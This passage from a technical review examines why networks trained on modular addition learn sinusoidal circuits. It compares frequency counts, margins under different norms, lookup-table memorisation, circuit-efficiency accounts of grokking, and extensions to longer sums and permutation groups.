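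Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found a similar number of frequencies in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates an internal state after each. The network trained on 30% of the table for p = 113 and learned to answer the rest correctly. Its weights and internal states had most of their strength at the same six frequencies: 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Repeated runs, trained on between 30% and 70% of the table, gave six to eight frequencies.

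Rangamani also removed frequencies from the trained network. Removing any single one of the six left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. When Rangamani removed them one after another, accuracy was 100% after two, 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four, 6.2% after five and no better than chance after all six. The network therefore relied on several frequencies, but far fewer than 56. Rangamani points out that most theoretical work constructs networks that use every frequency.

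### What extra frequencies add to the margin

A network needs only one frequency to answer correctly. Wang and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks with sinusoidal weights and random phases that obey the phase rule. As such a network widens, the probability that it answers correctly tends to 1 for any choice of non-zero frequencies, even if all the neurons share the same one.

The margin is another matter. Suppose a quadratic network has F frequencies with equal amplitudes, and a group of eight neurons for each, as in the construction of Morwani and colleagues. At L2,3 norm 1, its logit for c is

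√(2/27)/p^(3/2) × the average of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) over the F frequencies.

The factor in front does not depend on F, because each group has 1/F of the total cubed norm and its output is proportional to that share. So to compare designs, we only need the gap between the correct answer and each wrong one. For an answer that is wrong by d, the gap at frequency k is 1 − cos(2πkd/p). We average this gap over the network's frequencies for each d, and the margin is proportional to the smallest of these averages.

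With a single frequency, some wrong answer differs in phase from the correct one by only 2π/p, so the smallest gap between the correct answer's score and a wrong one's is 1 − cos(2π/p). At p = 71 this is 0.0039, about 0.4% of the largest possible margin, which is 71/70, or about 1.014. The single-frequency network would need 6.4 times the norm to reach the same unnormalised margin as a max-margin network.

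We find the best possible value by averaging over the wrong answers. For any frequency, the cosines at all p values of d add up to 0. The correct answer, d = 0, contributes 1, so the cosines for the wrong answers add up to −1. Their p−1 gaps therefore add up to (p−1) + 1 = p, and the average gap is p/(p−1). This average is the same for every frequency, and therefore for any equally weighted set of frequencies.

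Adding frequencies can therefore make the gaps over the wrong answers more even, but it cannot raise their average. The smallest gap is largest when all the gaps are equal, and using all the frequencies together achieves this.

A max-margin network must use every non-zero frequency in equal strength, because otherwise the gaps between the correct answer's score and each wrong answer's score would not all be equal. The equations in the proof imply that each frequency has exactly 2/(p−1) of the network's total cubed norm, or 1/35 at p = 71.

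He et al. measured the benefit of extra frequencies in networks of 128 neurons, all of the same fixed scale, at p = 23. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Because the number of neurons never changed, this experiment does not test whether extra frequencies are still worthwhile when each one needs extra neurons.

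### The same comparison under L2

The case p = 13, which has six non-zero frequencies, shows how the choice of norm affects the answer. Frequency 1 alone has its smallest gap, 0.115, for answers that are wrong by 1. Frequency 5 separates those answers well, with a gap of 1.749, so the two gaps average 0.932. The pair's smallest average gap is 0.656, for answers that are wrong by 2 or 3, where the individual gaps are 0.432 and 0.879.

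Under L2, each extra frequency lowers the combined output. When F groups share a fixed sum of squared weights, every amplitude falls by a factor of √F. The output of each group depends on the cube of the amplitude, so it falls by a factor of F^(3/2). There are F groups, so the combined output falls by a factor of √F. The table shows this factor applied to four designs with eight neurons per frequency.

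| Frequencies | Neurons | Smallest average gap (L2,3 comparison) | The same divided by √F (L2 comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 1, 5 | 16 | 0.656 | 0.464 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 24 | 0.783 | 0.452 |
| All six | 48 | 1.083 | 0.442 |

The values in each column omit a constant factor, which doesn't affect how the designs rank. Multiplying the L2,3 column by 0.00581 and the L2 column by 0.00205 gives the actual margins. The network with all six frequencies clearly has the largest margin under L2,3, but under L2 its margin is about 5% smaller than that of the network with two frequencies.

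The table compares only four designs, so it does not prove which network has the largest L2 margin. Other designs could weight the frequencies unequally or use fewer neurons for each. Six neurons per frequency can produce exactly the same output if the phases of u, v and w advance by 60°, 240° and 300° from each neuron to the next, because all the unwanted terms then cancel. Using six neurons leaves the L2,3 margins unchanged but raises every L2 margin in the table by 15%, so none of the four designs is optimal under L2.

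The advantage of using few frequencies can be much larger when p is larger. Consider a quadratic network at p = 113 built from the six frequencies that Rangamani found, again with equal amplitudes and eight neurons per frequency. Its smallest average gap is 0.512, for answers that are wrong by 23, compared with 1.009 for a network with all 56 frequencies. The six-frequency network therefore has about half the largest L2,3 margin. Under L2, we divide the gaps by √6 and √56 to get 0.209 and 0.135, so the six-frequency network's margin is about 55% higher. Rangamani's network was of a different kind, so this calculation does not explain the frequencies it learned.

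### When spreading the weight is free

The L2 norm raises each neuron's size to the power b = 2 before summing, and the L2,3 norm uses b = 3. Suppose N neurons of equal size have a total norm of 1. Each then has size N^(−1/b), and in a network of degree ν its output is proportional to N^(−ν/b). If the outputs add up, their total is proportional to N^(1−ν/b).

When b = ν, the exponent is zero, so we can spread the weight over more neurons without reducing the output. When b is smaller than ν, spreading reduces the output. Morwani and colleagues remark that they set the outer exponent b equal to the degree ν because their proof needs the output to stay the same when the weight is spread.

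A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases has degree 2, which matches the exponent of L2, so ordinary weight decay does not penalise it for spreading its weight over every frequency. This fits the nearly even spread of frequencies that Morwani and colleagues found in their ReLU network with an L2 penalty. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports nearly equal numbers of neurons at every non-trivial frequency in two-layer networks trained on the full table for a generalised form of modular addition.

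An even spread of neurons across frequencies is weak evidence for an effect of the norm, however. It could also arise by chance if, as He and colleagues argue, each neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency comes to dominate it.

Deeper networks have a higher degree, because each layer of weights adds one. If a network had a separate sub-network for each of F frequencies, an L2 limit would divide their combined output by √F at degree 3 and by F at degree 4. The limit can therefore favour using few frequencies in deeper networks. This is an inference from how the outputs scale, and no theorem establishes it for trained networks. Real networks can share weights between frequencies, which would make the loss of output smaller, and many have biases or other parts that do not scale in this way.

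Experiments by McCracken and colleagues fit this inference. They trained networks of 1,024 neurons per hidden layer at moduli from 59 to 66, with an L2 penalty. Networks with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer learned nearly all the frequencies, about half as many as the modulus. The number fell sharply when they added a second hidden layer, and it also fell when they replaced the one-hot inputs with a trainable embedding, a learned list of 128 numbers for each input. Either change adds a layer of weights, which raises the degree of a ReLU network without biases from 2 to 3.

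McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the number of frequencies falls. The L2 penalty is one possible reason, but their experiments do not separate it from other effects of the extra layer on training. The training method can also matter. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of how the learning rule affects the solution, two networks at p = 31 both relied on a small set of input frequencies, but one spread its dependence over more of them than the other.

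### How the number of frequencies grows with the modulus

McCracken and colleagues also counted frequencies for moduli up to 4,999 in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain networks of fully connected layers) and up to 4,013 in transformers. The moduli included primes, powers of two and other composite numbers. The transformers were of the two types described in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which combine the embedded inputs in different ways. In all three kinds of network, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very closely. At moduli 89 and 91, the counts were close to the natural logarithm of the modulus, which is about 4.5 in both cases.

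A theorem in the same paper gives a reason why so few can be enough. It models the logits as a sum of m cosines of equal height whose frequencies are chosen at random. For a modulus n, suppose that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where ρ and δ are between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm. If ρ is 1/2 and δ is about 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln n. At n = 113 that means five frequencies. The lead is proportional to m, so a number of frequencies of order log n gives a logit margin of order log n.

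The derivation is heuristic because it replaces each cosine with a parabola, which overstates the gaps, and treats the frequencies as continuous. For prime moduli, we can check the conclusion with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent random numbers is likely to differ from its expected value.

For a fixed wrong answer, the cosine at a random non-zero frequency has an expected value of −1/(p−1). The probability that the average gap over m random frequencies is δ or less is therefore at most e^(−m(1−δ)²/2). Answers that are wrong by d and by −d have the same gap, so the probability that any wrong answer has an average gap of δ or less is at most (p−1)/2 times this bound. A number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to make that probability small. At p = 113, 17 random draws give a better than even chance that every average gap exceeds 0.25. The bound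 is conservative, since Rangamani's six frequencies already give a smallest average gap of 0.512.

McCracken and colleagues' theorem uses an unnormalised margin, which grows partly because each new cosine adds to the logits with no limit on the weights. With the L2,3 norm fixed at 1, the eight-neuron design with order log p frequencies retains at least a fixed fraction of the largest margin, however large p is. With the L2 norm fixed at 1, that design's margin shrinks roughly as 1/(p^(3/2) √(log p)), while the margin with all frequencies shrinks roughly as 1/p², so the advantage of using few frequencies grows with the modulus, at least among designs of this type.

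### The approximate Chinese remainder account

McCracken and colleagues interpret the small sets of frequencies as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the one number in both sets.

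A sinusoid can pick out a coset when its frequency divides the modulus. At modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. At modulus 67, exact repetition of this kind is impossible, but a step of 6 still moves the frequency-11 wave through 66/67 of a turn, so its values at 0, 6 and 12 are nearly equal. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers linked by such steps an approximate coset.

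In this account, each ReLU neuron in the first layer is active when the answer is in or near its approximate coset. Different frequencies group the numbers differently, and the output layer adds up the evidence. A sinusoid only lowers the scores of numbers outside a coset, while the exact theorem rules them out, so the network needs several frequencies to score the correct answer clearly above the rest, as with frequencies 1 and 5 at p = 13. The account also links the number of frequencies to the exact theorem, which splits a modulus n into at most log₂ n parts.

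McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus was composite. At modulus 66, networks did prefer frequencies that divide the modulus. But they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that did not match any exact coset, and the two kinds of neuron behaved similarly. In MLPs with up to four hidden layers, McCracken and colleagues replaced the inputs to every neuron with fitted sinusoids and kept 100% accuracy under many training settings. The later layers of transformers also needed terms that depend on a+b.

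These results support the idea that different architectures share a sinusoidal form. They are weaker evidence for the comparison with remainders, because any sinusoidal neuron has approximate cosets by definition, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is a stricter test. The deeper networks and those with embeddings pass it, but one-hot networks with a single hidden layer fail it because they learn nearly every frequency, even though a few would be enough.

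## How much smaller is the Fourier circuit's norm than a lookup table's?

The networks compared so far all add using sinusoids and differ mainly in how many frequencies they use. The lookup-table network uses no sinusoids. If networks learn sinusoids because they allow a smaller norm, the lookup table should need a larger one, and we can calculate how much larger.

### The margin of a lookup table

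Morwani and colleagues say that networks like their lookup table have a lower margin than sinusoidal ones, but not how much lower. The figures below are calculated from their formulas.

For a fair comparison, we should scale the table to minimise its norm. In the original version, the two neurons for each pair have non-zero entries of sizes 1, 1 and 1/4 in u, v and w. The output for a pair depends only on the product of these three sizes, and for a fixed product the norm is smallest when the sizes are equal. We therefore give every non-zero entry size α and keep the original signs. On their own pair, the first neuron contributes (2α)²α = 4α³ and the second contributes nothing. On every other pair, their contributions still sum to zero. Setting 4α³ = 1 makes the correct answer lead by exactly 1.

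Each neuron has norm √3 α, and the cube of that is 3√3 α³ = 3√3/4, or about 1.30. The cubes for all 2p² neurons add up to about 2.60p². Dividing the lead of 1 by this sum gives the margin at L2,3 norm 1:

lookup margin = 2/(3√3 p²) ≈ 0.385/p².

The original weights give only 0.169/p², so the rescaling more than doubles the margin.

At p = 71, the lookup table's margin is about 0.000076 and the Fourier maximum is 0.000461, about six times larger. The norms differ by less because norm varies with the cube root of the margin. To reach margin 1, the table needs an L2,3 norm of 23.6 and the Fourier circuit needs 12.9, a ratio of 1.82.

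For general p, the ratio of margins is p^(3/2)/(√2 (p−1)), which is close to √(p/2). The ratio of norms therefore grows only like p^(1/6), and the table's norm reaches ten times the Fourier circuit's only when p is about two million.

| p | Fourier margin ÷ lookup margin | Lookup norm ÷ Fourier norm | Training pairs at which they tie | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3.5 | 1.52 | 149 | 28% |
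| 71 | 6.0 | 1.82 | 834 | 17% |
| 113 | 7.6 | 1.96 | 1,684 | 13% |
| 997 | 22.3 | 2.82 | 44,476 | 4% |

The L2 norm, which ordinary weight decay penalises, puts the table at a greater disadvantage because the table spreads its weight over 2p² neurons. At p = 113 and L2 norm 1, the table's margin is 0.272/p³, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The circuit built from Rangamani's six frequencies, with 48 neurons, has a margin of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 89 times the table's. To reach the same margin as the circuit, the table needs about 4.5 times the norm.

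### When only part of the table is in the training set

The last two columns of the table concern training on t pairs instead of all p². A lookup-table network then needs only t entries, so its L2,3 margin on the training pairs rises to 0.385/t. The Fourier circuit has the same lead on every pair, so leaving some out does not change its margin. The two are equal when

t = √2 √p (p−1).

At p = 71, the table and the Fourier circuit have equal margins at about 834 of the 5,041 pairs. The table has the larger margin with fewer pairs, and the Fourier circuit does with more. Under L2, the table and the six-frequency circuit at p = 113 tie at about 640 pairs instead of 1,684.

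Better ways to memorise would move the tie to a larger training set. For example, subtracting the mean from each list w lowers its norm and leaves every lead unchanged, which raises the table's margin by 0.7% at p = 71. Networks that store several pairs in the same neurons might gain much more. Theorem 7 covers only the full table, so the best network for a partial table may be neither a lookup table nor a Fourier circuit.

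### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, had already proposed that a competition of this kind causes grokking. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. Weight decay should then favour the more efficient of two circuits that both fit the training data. A generalising circuit handles new examples without changing, so its efficiency should not depend on training set size, whereas a memorising circuit has to store each new example and should become less efficient as the training set grows. At some critical dataset size the two should be equally efficient.

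Grokking also requires the generalising circuit to develop more slowly than the memorising one. In a simulation with two hard-coded circuits, Varma and colleagues saw delayed generalisation when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. The test loss never fell when they made that circuit less efficient, and the delay disappeared when both circuits learned at the same speed.

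"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" tested its predictions about efficiency on one-layer transformers at p = 113. The networks that only memorise were trained on random labels. The networks that only generalise were trained on large training sets, and came from runs in which sinusoids of a+b−c made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. For a given logit size, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm as the training set grew, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed flat. Results varied widely between random initialisations, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

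The theory also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until they answered every pair correctly, then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten random starts at each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The subset size at which this began hardly changed with the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this, because weight decay strength does not affect which circuit is more efficient. They also found ungrokking on nine other tasks, and for most of them the transition again did not depend on weight decay.

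They expected that some networks with training sets near the critical size might generalise only partially, which they call semi-grokking. They trained 200 new networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six ended with clearly intermediate accuracy on unseen pairs, including one at 83%. Others plateaued temporarily. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed near 55% for ten million passes through the data before it reached 100%.

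The L2,3 tie at 1,684 pairs falls inside this range, but probably by coincidence. The transformers had a different architecture, and their weight decay acted on the L2 norm, for which the same calculation puts the tie at about 640 pairs. The experiments also didn't show a single threshold. Networks that started from a perfect solution kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

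Semi-grokking is also harder to explain than ungrokking. Varma and colleagues prove a theorem about separate circuits that give identical logits on the training data, assuming that scaling a circuit's logits by w scales its norm by w^(1/κ). With L2 weight decay, the optimum mixes the circuits only if κ is below 2, and otherwise uses only the most efficient one. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, but κ corresponds to the degree of homogeneity, which is at least 2 for a ReLU network with a hidden layer and no biases. Taken literally, the theorem predicts no lasting mixture in such a network unless the circuits are equally efficient. Real circuits can share weights, and training can stop short of the optimum, so the observed mixtures do not refute the general idea.

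The lookup-table network is an imperfect model of memorisation for a related reason. All its logits are zero on a pair it has not stored, so adding even a weak Fourier circuit would produce the right answer. Intermediate accuracy requires a memorising circuit that gives wrong answers higher logits than the right one on unseen pairs, as in Varma and colleagues' model.

### Later evidence for and against the norm account

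In several later experiments, the norm also fell as networks generalised. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had a clear delay before generalising, and in all 14 the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which studied networks with about 12,000 parameters, measured a threshold in the share of examples a network must see and describes the critical dataset size as that threshold's mechanistic counterpart.

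A more informative test is a task where the memorising solution has the smaller norm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found one in sparse parity, which asks whether a few relevant bits in a longer string contain an odd number of ones. Its norm measure ended 1.64 to 1.97 times higher than at memorisation, and no run grokked. In modular multiplication, all 20 runs grokked. At p = 97, the memorising networks for multiplication had a norm measure of about 9,600, compared with 3,900 for addition. A lookup table's norm depends on the number of entries, not the operation, so it cannot explain that difference.

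The main objection is that grokking can occur without weight decay, as Power and colleagues and Gromov had already observed. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites Golechha (2024), who found grokking outside the range of L2 norms previously associated with it and concluded that the L2 norm alone cannot explain grokking. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) instead treats grokking as a competition between the time needed to memorise and the time needed to generalise, with experiments on modular division.

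Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments refute the link between generalisation and weight decay or shrinking norms. They first trained a transformer to add and subtract modulo 113. They then trained a second network on the same operations modulo 107, partly by having it imitate the first network's output probabilities (distillation). Given only 20% of the pairs, networks trained on the answers alone failed to generalise within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. Distilled networks generalised quickly even without weight decay, and their norms rose throughout.

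These results show that networks can generalise without a falling norm, but they are weaker evidence against efficiency. Efficiency depends on the norm at a given logit size, and a network's total norm can rise while its logits rise faster. Distillation also gives the second network information that the answers alone do not contain. When Singh and colleagues trained networks without distillation, weight decay did matter. At 30% of the pairs, networks trained without weight decay had not grokked after 15,000 iterations.

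They place the critical dataset size at about 25% of the table, well above the 12% to 16% at which Varma and colleagues saw generalisation. Differences in training time probably account for much of the gap. Power and colleagues found that the delay before generalisation grows very steeply as the training set shrinks, and Varma and colleagues trained some networks for tens of millions of passes. A network that has not generalised after 30,000 iterations may still have a training set large enough for the generalising circuit to be more efficient.

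### Why early training fails to generalise

The efficiency account does not explain why memorisation comes first. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute this in *Why Do You Grok?* to an early phase in which training hardly changes a network's features, the quantities it computes from its inputs. While the weights stay close to their random starting values, the network behaves approximately like a kernel method. Such a method fixes a measure of similarity between inputs in advance, then predicts from a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples.

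For modular addition, that similarity measure contains no information about the order of the numbers. The inputs are one-hot and the starting weights are random, so renaming the numbers does not change how well the method learns on average. It therefore does equally well on every scrambled version of the addition table, and no fixed set of features can suit them all unless the training set is large. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, for some constant C, training on fewer than Cp² pairs gives an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. The table has p² entries, so the method needs a fixed share of them however large p is.

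The theorem does not give a useful value for that share. It also does not rule out high accuracy, since the correct answer can have the highest score even when the squared error is large. Mohamadi and colleagues leave a bound on accuracy as an open problem. They also prove that, in a version of the task with a squared-error loss, a wide enough quadratic network can fit its training data perfectly in this phase, which together with the theorem explains how a network can memorise without generalising.

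Their experiments support this explanation. In quadratic networks and one-layer transformers, the measure of similarity barely changed until the network had fitted the training set, then changed drastically. Smaller starting weights reduced the delay and could remove it, because the weights had to grow, and the features had to change, before the network could fit anything. This also made training slower.

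### How many pairs are enough?

Once a network's features can change, a preference for small weights can reduce the data it needs. The guarantee that about p^(5/3) training pairs are enough applies to quadratic networks whose margin is within a constant factor of the largest under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest single weight. The network's width must also be at least 8p and at most a constant multiple of p. The proof adds random noise to every weight. If the margin is large compared with the weights, the noise doesn't change the predictions, and a standard theorem then limits the error on unseen pairs to about √(p^(5/3)/n) for n training pairs, up to logarithmic factors.

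If the ℓ∞ norm is capped at 1, so that no weight exceeds 1 in size, the Fourier circuit with 4(p−1) neurons has a lead of 2p, by the formula for the eight-neuron groups. The lookup-table network has a lead of only 4, whatever p is, because almost all its weights are zero and zero weights do not lower the ℓ∞ norm.

The full table has p² pairs, so p^(5/3) pairs is a fraction p^(−1/3) of it, or 24% at p = 71 and 21% at p = 113. The theorem leaves out constants and logarithms, so these percentages are not predicted thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks for classification on 2p^(5/3) pairs with a very weak ℓ∞ penalty, and the networks first overfitted, then generalised. The largest weight did not grow with p, which fits the assumption behind the guarantee.

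A network with periodic functions built in can generalise from even fewer examples. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replaced the ReLU with a sine and showed that two sine neurons are enough to compute modular addition exactly. They proved that any sine network of fixed width that fits its training data generalises from about p examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner that treats all answer labels alike can do substantially better. This guarantee does not depend on a preference for small weights. A two-neuron sine network has 4p weights, too few to memorise a large part of a table with p² entries.

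## Does the result extend to longer sums and to other groups?

Adding two numbers is the simplest of a large family of tasks that includes adding more than two numbers and combining other objects, such as permutations. The proof of Theorem 7 extends to many of these tasks, with sinusoids replaced by their equivalent in each case.

### Sums of k numbers

*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* extends the theorem to sums of k numbers modulo a prime p. Each neuron has k input lists u₁, …, u_k and one output list w, and contributes

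(u₁(a₁) + … + u_k(a_k))^k w(c)

to the logit for c. The activation is the k-th power because its expansion contains k! u₁(a₁)…u_k(a_k), the only term that depends on all k inputs. The network has degree k+1, so the theorem uses the L2,k+1 norm, which has (k+1)-th powers in place of the cubes in L2,3. With at least 2^(2k−2)(p−1) neurons, the largest margin is

γ* = 2(k!) / ((2k+2)^((k+1)/2) (p−1) p^((k−1)/2)).

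Theorem 7 is the case k = 2. Networks with this margin have the same form for larger k. Each neuron has a single frequency, every frequency occurs in at least one neuron, and the phases of the k input lists add up to the phase of w.

The width comes from a construction that expands the cosine of a₁ + … + a_k − c into 2^k products of sines and cosines and uses 2^(k−1) neurons for each product. That makes 2^(2k−1) neurons per frequency, which is 8 for two numbers and 128 for four. The paper takes this as evidence that the number of neurons must grow exponentially with k, but the theorem only shows that this width is sufficient, and fewer neurons are enough even for two numbers.

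The main experiment used k = 4, p = 47 and 2,944 neurons, exactly the width in the theorem. The network trained on half of the 47⁴ (about 4.9 million) possible inputs. It had about 692,000 weights for these 2.4 million training examples, so it had little room to store them one by one. After training, almost all of each neuron's strength was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 23 frequencies. Sums of three and five numbers gave similar results.

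A lookup table is also at a greater disadvantage on longer sums. If we extend the two-neuron construction to k numbers, the table needs 2^(k−1) neurons for each input, and its largest margin is k!/((k+1)^((k+1)/2) p^k). The Fourier margin is larger by a factor of p^((k+1)/2)/(2^((k−1)/2)(p−1)). At p = 47, this factor is 5 for two numbers and 116 for four. To reach the same margin, the table therefore needs 1.7 times the Fourier circuit's norm for two numbers and 2.6 times for four.

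The paper also includes experiments on one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads, which determine how strongly each input affects the others. For sums of four numbers modulo 31, the weights that set these strengths formed two-dimensional cosine patterns. The theorem doesn't cover attention, so this is an empirical resemblance.

In further transformer experiments, grokking became weaker as k rose from 2 to 5. But the modulus also fell from 97 to 5, and the number of possible inputs varied between 3,125 and 29,791, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of k.

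### Groups, irreps and characters

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. The rule is associative, so the placement of brackets doesn't matter. The set has an identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to p−1 form a group under addition modulo p.

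The permutations of three objects form another group, called S3. It has six elements: the identity, three swaps of two objects, and two cycles that move all three. The product ab means "apply b, then a". Unlike in addition, the order matters. Swapping objects 1 and 2 and then objects 2 and 3 gives one of the cycles, and doing the swaps in the opposite order gives the other. The network's task is to predict ab from a and b.

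A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that the matrix for ab is the product of the matrices for a and b. An irreducible representation, or irrep, cannot be split into smaller blocks. S3 has three irreps:

- The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every element.
- The sign irrep assigns −1 to the swaps and 1 to the other elements.
- The standard irrep uses 2×2 matrices. If the objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, the cycles rotate the triangle and the swaps reflect it.

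The character χ of an irrep is the trace of its matrices, the sum of their diagonal entries.

| Irrep | Dimension d | χ at the identity | χ at the 3 swaps | χ at the 2 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

All the swaps have the same character because they differ only in how we label the objects. A set of elements related in this way is called a conjugacy class.

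For other groups, irreps take the place of frequencies. An irrep R assigns a d×d matrix to each group element, so each of the d² matrix positions gives a list with one number per element. The irreps of S3 give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 lists, and any list of six weights is a combination of them. The counterpart of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) is χ(abc⁻¹), the trace of R(a)R(b)R(c)⁻¹. When c is the correct answer, this product is the identity matrix, and the trace has its largest value, d.

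### The theorem for groups

Morwani and colleagues prove the counterpart of Theorem 7 as their Theorem 9. It applies to quadratic networks and to groups whose irreps are all real, a class that includes every group of permutations of n objects, Sn. Modular addition has complex irreps and needs its own theorem. Let |G| be the number of elements in the group, and let each sum below run over the non-trivial irreps. The theorem has two conditions:

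- The network has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons.
- For every conjugacy class C except the identity, Σ d^1.5 χ(C) is negative.

The largest L2,3 margin is then

γ* = 2 / (3 √(3|G|) Σ d^2.5).

In any network with this margin, each neuron's three lists are combinations of the lists from a single non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one neuron.

For S3, the character sum is negative for both the swaps, where it is 1 × (−1) + 2^1.5 × 0 = −1, and the cycles, where it is 1 × 1 + 2^1.5 × (−1) = −1.83. The width condition is 2 × (1³ + 2³) = 18 neurons. The largest margin is 2/(12.73 × 6.66), or about 0.0236, where 12.73 is 3√18 and 6.66 is Σ d^2.5 = 1 + 5.66.

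The condition on characters comes from the certificate method. If neurons for S3 were scored using the plain average of wrong logits, which works for modular addition, the best sign neuron would score 41% higher than the best neuron of the standard irrep. But a network of sign neurons can only determine whether the answer is a swap.

Morwani and colleagues therefore weight the wrong answers unequally, so that the best neurons of all the non-trivial irreps tie. For S3, each wrong answer that differs from the right one by a swap has weight 0.150, and each one that differs by a cycle has weight 0.275. These weights are the character sums with their signs reversed, divided by Σ d^2.5. If a character sum were positive, its weight would be negative, so the weighted average could exceed the highest wrong logit and the bound would fail.

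Morwani and colleagues tested the theorem on S3, S4 and S5, using the full table and an L2,3 penalty.

| Group | Elements | Sufficient width | Width used | Largest margin | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 0.0236 | 50,000 |
| S4 | 24 | 126 | 200 | 0.00208 | 50,000 |
| S5 | 120 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 0.000133 | 75,000 |

The sufficient widths and largest margins in this table come from the formulas. In all three cases the margin approached the theoretical maximum and each neuron settled in a single irrep. Irreps of higher dimension had more neurons, as in the construction behind the theorem.

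Among the groups Sn, the character condition holds up to n = 5. S5 satisfies it narrowly, since the sum for permutations that cycle all five objects is −0.30. S6 fails it, since the standard character table gives a positive sum, 1 − 54 + 64 = 11, for permutations that cycle five of the six objects.

When the condition fails, Morwani and colleagues repeat the argument with a subset of the irreps and an equal number of conjugacy classes. This works if two systems of linear equations have suitable solutions. Each neuron still has a single irrep, but only the chosen irreps occur, and among the wrong answers, only those from the chosen classes tie for the highest score.

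### Matrix products or cosets?

Researchers disagree about what ReLU networks compute on permutation groups. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) analysed a network with one hidden layer trained on S5 and concluded that the network converts a and b to irrep matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the character of abc⁻¹.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different circuit, based on subgroups, in networks with one hidden layer trained on S5 and S6. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, and its cosets are shifted copies of it that divide up the whole group. In S5, for example, the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place form a subgroup. Its five cosets sort the permutations by where they send object 5.

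The two descriptions overlap, and a neuron's weights can fit both. We can write a permutation of five objects as a 5×5 matrix of zeros and ones that records where each object goes. Each entry is 1 for the permutations that send one particular object to one particular place, and these permutations form a coset. This matrix representation splits into the trivial irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep. A weight list that is constant on each of the five cosets for one object is therefore a list from the standard irrep plus a constant.

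Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but do not explain precisely how the neurons combine. They use their own explanation to write a program that guarantees a bound on a network's accuracy. If the explanation is right, the program can obtain a good bound without checking every input. For 100 networks trained on S5, it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for a full check. However, inspection showed that the explanation did not hold for some of the networks, so it does not fully reconcile the two accounts.

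In a quadratic max-margin network that meets the conditions of Theorem 9, the part of the logits that depends on c is a sum of characters. The theorem doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers squared activations and not ReLU.

### Rank as an alternative to margin

*Learning Words in Groups* (Shutman, Louidor and Tessler, 2025) explains the same structure without using a norm. The paper represents the task as a three-dimensional array with a 1 wherever c = ab and 0 elsewhere. The rank of this array is the smallest number of products f(a)g(b)h(c) that add up to it. A lookup table uses |G|² products, one for each pair (a, b).

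They mostly study a network whose neurons each compute one such product, so a network of m neurons can represent an array if and only if the array has rank m or less. A quadratic network needs two neurons for each product. A narrow network is therefore enough to represent an array of low rank.

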